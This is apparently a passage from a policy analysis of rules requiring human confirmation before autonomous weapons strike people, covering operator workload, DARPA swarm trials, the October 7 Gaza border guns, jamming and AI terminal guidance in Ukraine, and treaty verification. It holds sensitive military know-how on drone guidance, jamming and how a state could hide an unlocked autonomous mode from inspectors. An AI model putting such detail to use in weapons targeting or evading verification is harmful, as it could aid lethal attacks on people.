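If a robot can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can look after nine others while it works, so the fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, is 10. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, has refined the estimate by counting the time robots spend waiting for a busy operator, which lowers the fan-out.

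In a 2007 experiment, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets. Those with 16 missiles did significantly worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

The single operator approving squads is already at 67%, just under the 70% limit. The seven operators approving individuals are each far above it, and an army would need ten to keep each of them below it. The missiles in the experiment flew themselves, so the workload came from decisions about targets. This makes the experiment closer to confirmation than most studies of robot supervision are.

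But fan-out measures how many robots a person can supervise, while a confirmation rule only requires a person to approve strikes. If 100 drones search a wood and find 12 soldiers, the operator has at most 12 decisions to make. The drones that are searching, relaying radio signals or acting as decoys need no approval.

Hammes conflates these two limits in his argument about drone pilots. If software flew the drones, the roughly 3,300 Ukrainian pilots on duty at any one time would only have to approve strikes. If each approval took ten minutes and they spent 70% of their time on approvals, they could approve nearly 14,000 strikes an hour, roughly as many as in the whole American air campaign against Iran. Pilots are scarce because flying a drone takes a person's full attention, but a confirmation rule doesn't require anyone to fly one.

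An army attacking with its own swarm can also control when the confirmation requests come in. If its drones find 30 soldiers and one operator takes 10 seconds to check each, the operator finishes in five minutes. The drones can then attack all 30 at once, provided they have kept track of them. A very large attack needs more operators. Checking 1,000 different soldiers for 1,000 drones would take 10,000 seconds of operator time. If the drones could stay in the air for 30 minutes, six operators could just finish by working without a break, and eight could finish while staying under the 70% limit.

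Such an attack would be harder if the soldiers scattered when they heard the drones. The operators would then have to approve many strikes within seconds of one another, or let some soldiers escape. That is a real military disadvantage, though the army can often try again later.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence on how many robots one person can direct comes from OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OFFSET held six exercises at US Army training grounds built to look like towns. In the last one, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a team led by Raytheon BBN had one "swarm commander" use a virtual-reality headset to direct a swarm of flying and wheeled robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report the results in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and conclude that one person can.

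Before a mission, the team wrote a plan made up of "tactics", such as surrounding a building or searching its outside walls. During the mission, the commander started each phase, added new tactics and let software choose which robots would carry them out, but did not steer the robots. Adams compared this to a quarterback picking a play, according to Oregon State University.

The commanders wore sensors that recorded measures such as heart rate and posture. An algorithm combined these readings with others, such as background noise, to estimate each commander's workload every five seconds. It classed 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours of work. The commanders still completed their missions.

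The result is impressive, but the experiment was easier than a battle. The only two commanders had both helped develop the system and practised with it every week. The algorithm that estimated workload was trained on people doing a different task, supervising a simulated aircraft. It also took the visual part of the workload from a model instead of a measurement. An average can't show whether the overload came at moments when a mistake would have killed someone.

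The bigger difference from war was how the robots identified their enemies. DARPA used printed tags, similar to QR codes, to stand for enemy fighters, civilians and bombs. A robot read a tag, looked it up in a table and responded automatically. So the robots had no trouble telling a fighter from a civilian, and the commander didn't approve each attack. OFFSET shows that one person can direct about 100 robots, but not that the same person could also check whom they were attacking.

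*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), another OFFSET paper, describes a test in which the user marked regions on a tablet and the swarm worked out how to explore them. Choosing only places saves the user a great deal of attention. But a person who ordered attacks this way would be approving an area rather than confirming strikes on people.

Running a swarm also took several people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five kinds of job. The commander planned the mission, an operator turned the plan into instructions for the swarm, and others looked after the robots' condition and the work on the ground. Even in the Fort Campbell exercise, people had to change the batteries. Both operators and congestion limited a swarm's size. DARPA wanted to launch 250 vehicles, and *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown,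 2023) studies how the vehicles got in one another's way.

With a crew of that size, adding people to approve strikes looks feasible. Suppose each of 100 robots finds one enemy fighter every ten minutes, which would be a very busy battle. At 10 seconds per decision, approving every strike would occupy 1.7 people full time, or three people if each is to be busy less than 70% of the time. At a minute per decision, the same limit would require about 15 people, which is a lot but still far fewer than 100 pilots.

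### The guns on the Gaza border

The closest thing to a real test of human confirmation during a mass assault came on October 7, 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, broke through the Israeli border fence and attacked army bases and villages. Israel had put remotely operated machine guns along the fence. Each has a camera, and a soldier in an operations room watches the picture and fires by pushing a button, according to Greenberg's *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza*. The army calls the system Roeh-Yoreh, or "See-Shoot". Every shot therefore needed a person's decision, as a confirmation rule would require.

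Early reports suggested that the whole system failed at once. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*, which relies largely on anonymous officials, says that drones bombed communication towers and guns while snipers shot out cameras, "instantly rendering the border defenseless". The army denied rumours of a cyberattack. The drones were ordinary models that cost as little as $6,500 online, while the fence cost $1 billion, according to Stars and Stripes (2023).

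Other accounts agree about the drones and snipers but not about the scale of the damage. The Middle East Institute reports that drones dropped explosives into some of the gun turrets and into the generators that powered the communication towers. Halevy (2023), in *Courage Under Fire*, says that the attackers disrupted some of the guns and that the field observers, the soldiers who operated them, fired the rest. Halevy is a retired colonel who runs a company that sells control-room technology, so he has some interest in saying that remote control worked. The IDF (2023) made a similar claim nine days after the attack, when it badly needed good news.

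But later investigations, most of them unflattering to the army, also describe guns that kept working:

- At Netiv HaAsara, a village beside the fence, an operator killed at least ten attackers who were trying to storm it. There were four guns in the sector but only one working control station, so the operator had to choose which gun to use, according to Ynet's *37 soldiers didn’t stop 3 terrorists from killing 17 civilians*.
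- At the Yiftach outpost, colleagues told an observer named Isabella Sanger that all five guns were down. Sanger tested them anyway and found one that still fired. Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost* describes how she got clearance and opened fire on attackers who were trying to escape in a stolen army vehicle. They abandoned it and fled on foot. She missed at first because they hid behind barriers, then waited until they reached open ground and killed them.
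- At the Nahal Oz base, the observers' commander, Captain Shir Eilat, killed several attackers with the system before it stopped working completely, according to Rotlevy, Harel and Daphna-Tekoah (2024), in *Women Soldiers in War Rooms on the Gaza Front*, a collection of interviews with soldiers and their families.

So drones and gunfire put many of the guns out of action, and some of the others went unused because the army had too few control stations. None of these accounts gives a total for the whole border.

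### Would automatic fire have helped?

That depends on why a particular gun wasn't firing.

| What stopped the gun | Would an automatic mode have helped? |
|---|---|
| A drone destroyed it | No |
| A sniper destroyed its camera | No, unless it had another sensor |
| It lost contact with the operations room | Yes, if it still had power |
| The operator was using another gun | Yes |
| Attackers killed the operators or drove them out | Yes |

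The top two rows list the most widely reported causes, drones and snipers. An automatic gun is as easy to bomb as a remotely operated one. It might have shot some attackers before the drones reached it, but the drones struck in the opening minutes. A gun that could shoot down small drones would have been more useful, and the confirmation rule would have let it fire at them automatically.

Netiv HaAsara is the best case for the critics. The operator could fire only one of the four guns at a time. An automatic mode might have let all four fire at once, but so might three more control stations and soldiers, which the army could have provided at any time in the preceding years. The investigation found that the sector was short of people and equipment and that nobody had tried to fix this. Since the one operator stopped many of the attackers, it is plausible that a second would have stopped most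 of the rest.

The operators' own safety is harder to deal with. At Nahal Oz, the operations room was inside the base, less than a kilometre from the border. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that by 7:08 a.m. Eilat could hear attackers approaching the door and gave the order to abandon the position. The attackers later set the building on fire, and most of those sheltering there died. A gun that needs a person's approval stops firing when its operators are dead, a weakness an automatic gun wouldn't have had.

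An army could move the operators farther from the border, but many of them dislike the idea. Soldiers told Rotlevy and colleagues that when operators are on the same base as a battalion commander, the commander can walk in and look at the screens before deciding where to send troops. Several bereaved parents would have preferred the rooms to be somewhere safer. The guns could perhaps have had backup operators elsewhere while the main room stayed where it was, but that works only if the communication lines survive.

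It is less clear that operators had too many people to look at. Ynet reports that 65 attackers reached Nahal Oz in the first half hour, about 50 more by 9:00 and another 100 by 10:00. If the first 65 had arrived evenly, one operator spending 10 seconds on each would have been busy only 36% of the time. But they came in groups, in trucks and on motorcycles, and at 6:46 about 40 were together in one corner of the base. At 10 seconds per decision, one operator would have needed nearly seven minutes to approve strikes on them individually, or 40 seconds in groups of ten. A tank crew made one decision to fire a single shell into that corner, which killed five people.

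The screens may have been a worse problem than the number of people. One observer at the Kerem Shalom post told Rotlevy and colleagues that red lines covered so much of the display that it was hard to click on anything and raise the alarm. A newly trained soldier who had come to take over the shift was getting very stressed. An operator in that position may need much longer than 10 seconds to approve a strike, so the calculation above probably overestimates how quickly operators could respond.

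Automatic guns could also have killed people who were not attacking. Halevy says that the first attackers looked like the farmers who worked near the fence every day. If the guns had always been on automatic, they would either have failed to shoot these men or have shot real farmers on earlier days. Later in the morning, unarmed Gazans crossed the border to loot, and the attackers took captives back to Gaza. A gun set to shoot anyone crossing the border could have killed the looters and the captives.

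The army could instead have kept the automatic mode off until an emergency, but someone would have had to recognise the emergency very quickly. At Nahal Oz, rockets began falling at 6:29, an observer spotted the first group approaching at 6:31, and explosives blew open the fence at 6:33. An officer could in principle have turned the mode on in those few minutes, but the same army had left the base with one guard at the gate and its tank crews off standby. The officer would also have had to turn the mode off again before Israeli troops arrived or captives came through.

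Helicopter pilots faced a similar choice later that morning when they saw a Humvee that the attackers had stolen from the base. They held their fire because kidnapped soldiers might have been inside. The confirmation rule wouldn't have required anyone to check the Humvee before a strike, because it counts as an object rather than a person.

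## Jamming and lost links

The attackers on the Gaza border bombed communication towers as well as remotely operated guns. Such a gun is useless without its link, even if only a few people are in front of it and they stay there for a long time. Similarly, a drone whose operator has to approve each strike on a person can't attack if the enemy cuts the radio link before the operator answers.

The objection about jamming differs from the one about speed. Slow approval prevents only the strikes that can't wait that long. When the link is jammed, approval takes at least as long as the jamming lasts, so a soldier who stands in the open for an hour can be as safe as one who shows himself for two seconds. Enemy soldiers also can't run faster in response to a confirmation rule, but their army can buy more jammers.

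A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone can't pick out its operator's signal. Most of the evidence on jamming comes from Ukraine, where both armies build millions of FPV ("first-person view") drones a year, small quadcopters that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target, where they explode. Jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment, but The Christian Science Monitor reports that they have become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. So they now protect people as well, and strikes on people are the ones that would need human confirmation.

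*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives figures for one Ukrainian drone team over six months in 2024 and 2025. Enemy jamming stopped 31% of the team's sorties. Unannounced Ukrainian jamming stopped about 3% more, and interference from other drones at least another 3%. Hills and buildings also blocked the signal, and drones often lost contact as they neared the ground.

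These losses don't measure how many strikes a confirmation rule would prevent, because Jajcay's drones needed a pilot to control them all the way to impact, while the rule requires only one decision. The rule's effect is the number of strikes an army would lose if its drones could do everything alone except choose which people to attack.

### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack without a link once a person has picked the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how this works in VGI-9, which drone makers called one of the most widely used systems:

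1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by live video. The screen also shows how badly jamming is disrupting the signal.
2. If the link starts to fail on the way, the pilot switches on a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out on the far side of the jamming.
3. The pilot searches for a target, using an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen.
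4. Having identified one by eye, the pilot locks the drone onto it.
5. The software steers the drone into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections. If it doesn't, the drone carries on alone.

A similar module from the company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target, and one algorithm follows the target while another flies the drone. According to Breaking Defense (2025), software guides the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres of such flights. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives 400 to 500 metres for The Fourth Law's module.

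A drone that can finish its attack without a link once the pilot has locked on to the target satisfies a confirmation rule, as long as the pilot locks on before the drone flies into the jamming.

According to CSIS, portable jammers reach about 200 to 300 metres, while target-recognition software had extended its range in combat from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre. A drone that spots a tank at 1 kilometre therefore has at least 700 metres to fly before it comes within jamming range. At an assumed 20 metres a second, the pilot has 35 seconds, enough for a 20-second approval.

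A man on foot is harder to identify before the link drops. Seen from the front, he covers about a tenth of the area that a tank does, so the same camera shows him in the same detail at only about a third of the distance, or 330 metres. The pilot then has a second and a half to decide if the man's jammer reaches 300 metres, or six and a half seconds if it reaches 200 metres. A zoom lens would help, as would a second drone already watching him from farther away. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that terminal guidance answers the objection better for tanks, which the rule doesn't cover, than for infantry, which it does.

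### After the lock

A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 50 seconds to reach a target it locks onto from 1 kilometre away, and 15 seconds if it locks on from 300 metres. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can call the drone back in that time.

If the soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, the law now protects him, even though the pilot's approval was valid when it was given. Software that only follows a shape can't detect the change. Older weapons such as mortars have the same defect, because nobody can recall a shell, but a pilot with a working link could have turned the drone away. CSIS quotes a Russian soldier who saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainians, until he surrendered, so a soldier in his position may have only a drone to surrender to.

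The software may switch its lock to another person, for example when two soldiers pass each other in a trench. The drone will then attack somebody no operator approved, which breaks the confirmation rule outright. An army could program the drone to dive into empty ground if it loses track of its target, but fewer drones would then hit their targets.

### How much it raises hit rates

Most of the figures for terminal guidance come from people who make it, buy it or hope to.

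| Who gave the figure | When | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Ukrainian official, in The Christian Science Monitor | July 2024 | 30–50%, or as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a forecast) |
| Jajcay, from one team's sorties | 2024–25 | 43% | No figure |
| Officials and manufacturers interviewed by CSIS | By March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |

Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) also reports the developers' claim of an 80% hit rate. A Ukrainian drone unit commander who had tried the technology in the field described mixed results. The same article reports that jamming stops at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target, which is worse than Jajcay's team experienced.

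Nobody in the table compared guided and unguided drones under the same conditions, but Jajcay's figures allow a rough check. If software had prevented every loss to enemy jamming, and those drones had hit as often as the rest, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to 62% (43 ÷ 69). To reach 80%, the software would also have to prevent many of the other failures, such as pilots crashing into trees. It could prevent some of them, but better steering can't fix the about 10% of sorties in which the drone hit the target and the warhead didn't explode.

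An improvement in the hit rate from 43% to 62% would still be large, cutting the average number of drones an army needs per hit from 2.3 to 1.6. CSIS reports a much bigger reduction, from eight or nine drones per target to one or two, because it starts from a lower hit rate.

None of these figures separates human targets from vehicles. VGI-9 works best against large targets such as tanks and artillery, and The Fourth Law's module has a mode tuned for armour. In November 2025, Reuters quoted a pilot called Mex as saying there was "absolutely no way" to have hit one target 20 kilometres away without AI guidance, but that target also appeared to be a tank.

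AI guidance was rare at first. Breaking Defense notes that of nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, only 10,000 definitely had it. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described both armies as still racing to develop AI drones. By July 2026, Axe (2026) wrote in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described. It had spread to short-range FPV drones in 2025 and to larger "middle-strike" drones in 2026. Axe gives no hit rates, so "largely solved" may be too strong, but drones that need a person only to choose the target are no longer experimental.

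### Fibre-optic drones

A drone can also avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable, which it unwinds from a spool as it flies. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. This suits a confirmation rule better than terminal guidance does, because the pilot can watch the target and call off the strike until the moment of impact.

The cable also gives the pilot more time. Jajcay, who had no personal experience of these drones, says a pilot can land one beside a road and wait several hours for a vehicle to pass. A pilot could wait for soldiers in the same way, and would see them arrive and still have a working link.

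The main limits come from the cable:

- **Range.** The drone can't fly farther than the fibre on its spool. In 2025, a drone with 10 kilometres of fibre cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range.
- **Weight.** Ordinary telecoms fibre weighs roughly 70 grams a kilometre with its coating, so 10 kilometres of it weigh about 0.7 kilograms, plus the spool. The most common FPV drones carry at most 1.5 kilograms of explosive, so the cable could use up nearly half of what the drone can lift.
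- **Snagging.** If the fibre catches on an obstacle, the pilot can lose control. The drone can't double back or circle either, because it would tangle its own cable.

The ban on circling can make confirmation harder. An operator who isn't sure whether a man is armed would like to fly around him and look again. With a cable, the operator may have to decide on the first approach or land the drone and watch from the ground.

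Several operators told Jajcay that they resisted using fibre-optic drones, and the cable was in short supply. Supplies may have improved since 2025, but the cables will still catch on trees.

### A picture and a yes

A third answer to jamming is that approving targets takes little bandwidth. Scharre says in the CNAS statement that a link as slow as a 56K modem is enough. A pilot needs live video to fly a drone by hand, but if software flies it, the operator needs only a picture of the target and a way to approve or reject the strike.

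A slow link is harder to jam because the transmitter can put more energy into each bit. If live video needs 5.6 megabits a second, 100 times as much as the modem, then each bit on the slow link gets 100 times the energy at the same transmitter power. To drown it out, a jammer needs 100 times the power or has to be at a tenth of the distance, since radio power in open air falls with the square of the distance.

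A jammer beside the target is close to the drone and far from the operator, so it mainly stops the drone from receiving. But the drone only needs to receive a yes and a code showing that the yes is genuine, a message that can be even smaller than the picture it sends. The operator's radio can repeat this message on many frequencies until one copy gets through.

The drones in Jajcay's unit couldn't have done this because they used cheap, unencrypted analogue radios. Few FPV drones could hop between frequencies in 2025. Better radios cost more, which matters when an army expects to lose the drone. A slow link also doesn't help a drone behind a hill, which blocks short messages as well as long ones. A second drone hovering higher up can relay the signal, if the army has one to spare.

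### Moving people with no link at all

Scharre conceded in 2015 that some missions would still be impossible. An unmanned aircraft with no communications could attack a fixed target that a person had approved before take-off, as a cruise missile does. It couldn't hunt for mobile targets or defend itself against them unless it attacked without human approval.

A confirmation rule for strikes on people leaves a smaller gap than that, because many mobile targets are objects. Axe reports that Ukraine's middle-strike drones have been attacking supply convoys in a zone stretching about 150 miles behind the front. The rule would allow those drones to find and attack lorries with no human approval at all. It prevents a strike because of jamming only if:

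- the targets are people on foot;
- nobody could identify and approve them before the link failed;
- no cable, relay or slower radio can carry a picture out and an answer back;
- the link doesn't return before they get away.

CSIS describes long-range jammers with large generators that cover far more ground than portable ones. If infantry are moving through a wood within range of such a jammer, a drone that needs human approval may find them, fail to get approval because its link is jammed, and fly home with its explosives, while a drone that doesn't need approval could attack.

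The army may have other weapons for hitting infantry when a drone has no link. Jajcay couldn't remember the team hitting any target beyond the range of mortars, which a trained crew could fire in under five minutes and which no jammer can stop. But somebody has to see the infantry first, so mortars don't help much if the only camera that can see the infantry is on the drone with no link.

When a drone's link is jammed or lost, requiring human confirmation forfeits only the strikes that an autonomous drone would have landed. CSIS lists fog, snow, darkness, decoys and camouflage among the things that confuse recognition software. Neither CSIS nor Jajcay gives a figure for strikes on infantry that failed only because no person could approve them, so the size of this loss is unknown. It is probably largest close to the front, where soldiers are most often on foot and within range of a jammer.

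### Drones that choose their own targets

If hunting people with weapons that have no link to an operator were already valuable, armies would probably be doing it. There are several public claims that this has happened in Ukraine, but they describe quite different things.

The only claim of soldiers killed by drones with no link to an operator comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of the drone. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he told New Scientist in 2026 that ten such quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier and hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

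This attack would break a confirmation rule, but the only source for it is one person in the drone industry. Nobody watched the attack through the drones' cameras. People learned the result by flying other drones into the area afterwards, which suggests that a link there was possible at least some of the time. About three of the ten drones hit, which is no better than Jajcay's pilots managed by hand.

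A CSIS report published after the alleged attack concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", though its interviewees may have been unaware of a small test or unwilling to discuss one. The report does describe an autonomy kit called ZIR that can recognise infantry, civilian cars and minivans. Its makers say that a drone can carry instructions to find and attack targets within a set zone without communications, but CSIS reports no case of the kit killing anyone that way.

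The best-documented attack was Russian and targeted an object. On July 6, 2026, a drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, says that operators had sent the drone to that particular station, where its software was supposed to pick out a propane tank by itself. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached a tank. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, called these the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone using an autonomous system.

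Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drone was operating autonomously. It flew in a group of about six, and none of them sent radio signals. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for an operator to use. Investigators could read the code and said it showed what the drones had been trained to attack.

Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the attack looks, but reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the New York Times article. There is fairly strong evidence that Russia is flying drones without links, but weaker evidence of exactly what this drone did.

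A rule about strikes on people would not have prevented the attack, because the intended target was a propane tank. The case also does not show that Russia needed to remove the operator, since a petrol station doesn't move and someone could have marked the tanks on a photograph before launch. The missing antennas do show that the weapon was designed to work without an operator, so nobody could have approved or stopped the final choice even without jamming that day.

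Other reports of autonomous warfare describe machines that relied on human operators or were built to recognise equipment rather than people. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but CSIS notes that people controlled all the machines remotely. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described long-range drones whose software takes over for the final approach and recognises military equipment (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which drew partly on interviews with members of Ukraine's forces, found that drone autonomy still required significant pilot involvement.

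Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was also testing, in Russian-occupied Crimea, systems that select targets independently. According to Meduza, nobody has reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests, but it doesn't say whether the targets are people.

### What the two armies say about human approval

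UNITED24 Media reports that the current rules of Ukraine's defence ministry prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages. The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how binding the rules are or whether the Crimean tests are exempt.

The Ukrainians CSIS interviewed also wanted people to keep making engagement decisions, even as they automated everything else. But CSIS describes their "human in the loop" partly as an operator's ability to override the machine. An override only lets the operator veto a strike, and jamming can block it.

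Neither The Insider nor Meduza quotes a Russian official on whether a person must approve a strike. Russia is willing to build drones that attack petrol stations and can't receive an answer from an operator, but that doesn't show whether it would do the same with drones that hunt soldiers.

Ukraine has about as strong a reason as any country to drop human approval, because it is short of soldiers, its enemy jams constantly, and it is fighting for survival. Its ministry still requires verification, which is some evidence that an army can keep the requirement under jamming. The evidence would be stronger if Ukraine weren't also testing drones that can operate without verification. The requirement has become easier to keep, since terminal guidance and cables let people choose targets in places where Jajcay's drones would have crashed.

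## Adversaries who accept no such rule

Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify targets, while Russia has flown drones that have no antenna to receive an operator's approval. Critics of a confirmation rule fear that their own forces would have to wait for approval while the enemy's would not. The rule puts those forces at a disadvantage only if the enemy gains something by ignoring it, and the size of that gain depends on how much speed, numbers and jamming matter when the targets are people.

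### A game with two armies

Suppose armies A and B each choose whether to keep the rule or drop it. An army that drops it gains g, the value of the extra strikes on people it can make, and its opponent loses g. The army that drops the rule also loses c, which covers the civilians and surrendering soldiers its machines kill by mistake, accidents to its own troops and trouble with its allies. If both keep the rule, both score 0.

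With g = 10 and c = 3 (all the scores here are invented), the results are:

| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | A 0, B 0 | A −10, B 7 |
| A drops the rule | A 7, B −10 | A −3, B −3 |

A scores higher by dropping the rule whether B keeps it (7 against 0) or drops it (−3 against −10). The same goes for B. So both armies stop waiting for approval and score −3, although both would have scored 0 if they had both kept the rule. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the strongest form of the critics' case.

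If g is only 1, the results change:

| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | A 0, B 0 | A −1, B −2 |
| A drops the rule | A −2, B −1 | A −3, B −3 |

Now A does better by keeping the rule whatever B does. If B breaks it, A loses 1 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it too.

In general, dropping the rule changes A's score by g − c, whether B keeps the rule (from 0 to g − c) or drops it (from −g to −c). So A should drop it only if g is larger than c, whatever B does. If g is close to zero, A loses almost nothing by keeping the rule, even if B drops it.

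Drones that hunt A's soldiers by themselves will hurt A whether or not A builds its own. A can defend itself with jammers, nets and automatic guns that shoot down drones. The threat Robert Work asks about, "Terminators" that decide badly but fast, is a good reason to buy such guns. In this simple game, it justifies building Terminators only if they would have been worth building anyway.

The armies may also weigh the harm of dropping the rule, c, differently. If B cares little about killing civilians, its c might be 0.5, and it would drop the rule for a gain of 1. A, with a c of 3, should still keep it. B's decision reflects what the rule is worth to B, so it gives A no reason to do the same.

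The weakest assumption is that g stays the same whatever the enemy does. An army that is losing ground may value each extra strike more. Suppose A gains 2 from dropping the rule while B keeps it, but 5 once B has dropped it, and c is still 3. A should then keep the rule unless B drops it. In this case the critics are right that a rule has to bind both sides. A treaty could also help most here, because neither army wants to be the first to break it.

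### What the gain might be worth

One way to measure g is to count the extra drones an army would need to make up for the strikes it loses by waiting for confirmation. If it loses a share s of its strikes, it needs 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many drones to get the same number of hits. An army that loses one strike in twelve must fly 9% more drones, which a rich country can probably afford, while an army that loses half must fly twice as many.

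That calculation fails for cases like the two-man team at the bridge, because hitting other soldiers the next day doesn't reopen the crossing.

Shooting down missiles and drones isn't part of g, because the rule allows both armies to do it automatically. The remaining gains come mainly from short-range fire by unmanned guns, and from firing on crowds that rush a position or infantry whom a drone finds after its link has failed. Without measurements, it is hard to say whether g is nearer to 1 or to 10. It probably varies a lot. A small country with a long border and few soldiers has more to gain than a large one that attacks mostly buildings from the air.

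### How fast each promise can end

A government can commit its army to human confirmation through a treaty, a national rule or a battlefield order, and each takes a different amount of time to undo.

Treaties are the slowest kind of rule to leave. A state that wants to leave the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, must give a year's notice. If it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. The 1997 Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines requires six months' notice and has a similar wartime clause. These delays prevent a government from leaving as soon as a treaty puts it at a disadvantage, which is when critics would want to leave.

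Governments have sometimes dealt with this problem by making a promise conditional. Many joined the 1925 protocol against poison gas while reserving the right to use gas if an enemy used it first. A treaty requiring human confirmation with a similar reservation would answer much of the objection about adversaries, although a government could falsely accuse an enemy of violating the treaty as an excuse to stop complying.

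A national rule can change quickly. President Obama restricted American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is also policy rather than statute, so an administration can rewrite it without asking Congress.

An officer can, within minutes, cancel a battlefield order requiring human confirmation, but the weapon can strike without confirmation only if it has an automatic mode. If it doesn't, engineers must first write and test the software. How quickly an army can respond to an enemy that breaks the rule therefore depends on what it has already built as well as on the agreements its government has signed.

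The delay matters because it limits what the enemy can gain by breaking the rule first. Suppose a war lasts T days, and A needs L days to follow after B drops the rule. Taking g and c as daily amounts, B scores g − c on each of the first L days and −c on each day after that. Over the whole war,

B's total = gL − cT

With g = 10, c = 3 and a war of 100 days, B comes out ahead only if A takes more than 30 days to respond. An army that could respond in a week might therefore deter an enemy even in the prisoner's dilemma. Heins's proposal to support a ban while keeping the technology in reserve relies on this logic.

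There are two obvious weaknesses. First, the opening week may decide the war, in which case later consequences won't matter much to the winner. Second, A can respond only if it finds out what B has done. A well-prepared reserve makes this harder for everyone, because drones with a locked automatic mode look much the same from outside as drones with an unlocked one.

### What outsiders can check

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images and measure a warship's guns, but they may not be able to tell whether a drone waits for human approval before it strikes a person. The difference may be a few lines of software, and a drone that waits can have the same camera, computer, radio and warhead as one that doesn't. An army could show inspectors the version that waits and install the other later the same day.

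International law requires China, like many other countries, to review whether new weapons are lawful, but China reveals very little about these reviews. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako says that other major powers are similarly secretive and that compliance depends mainly on each state's assessment of itself.

Some evidence would still reach outsiders, especially once fighting began:

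- **Hardware.** A drone with no antenna and no cable can't ask for approval in flight. The wrecks from Zaporizhzhia are an example. But a drone that has an antenna may not use it.
- **Reaction times.** If a gun repeatedly hits people within half a second of their appearing, no person is approving the shots as they appear. A slower gun proves nothing, because a programmer can add a pause.
- **Records.** An operator's device could attach a coded signature and a time to every approval, and the weapon could refuse to fire without one. Inspectors reading the log later might find that one operator had approved 400 strikes in an hour, or one every nine seconds.
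- **People.** Insiders may talk to journalists, as the Israeli officers did about Lavender.

Signed records would work best against officers who drop the rule without permission. They'd be weaker against a government that had decided to cheat, since it would control the signing devices and could have a computer produce the signatures.

Better checks would be most valuable where each army is willing to keep the rule if it can trust the other to do the same. Weak checks may be good enough if an army would gain very little by secretly breaking the rule. A very large gain would give it a strong reason to cheat, and a breach is already easy to hide. The difficulty of verification is therefore a serious objection to a treaty only if the military gain is substantial.

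### The Geneva conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, provides the clearest recent evidence on who would accept binding rules. The delegates were discussing autonomous weapons of every kind, so a government's position there isn't necessarily its position on strikes against people. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, though, wanted the process to produce a prohibition on anti-personnel systems, according to Jurist.

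States had made some progress beforehand. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text defining these weapons. In October a coalition of 50 states asked the conference for a strict mandate to negotiate. An Ireland-led group proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year, according to a Guardian story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

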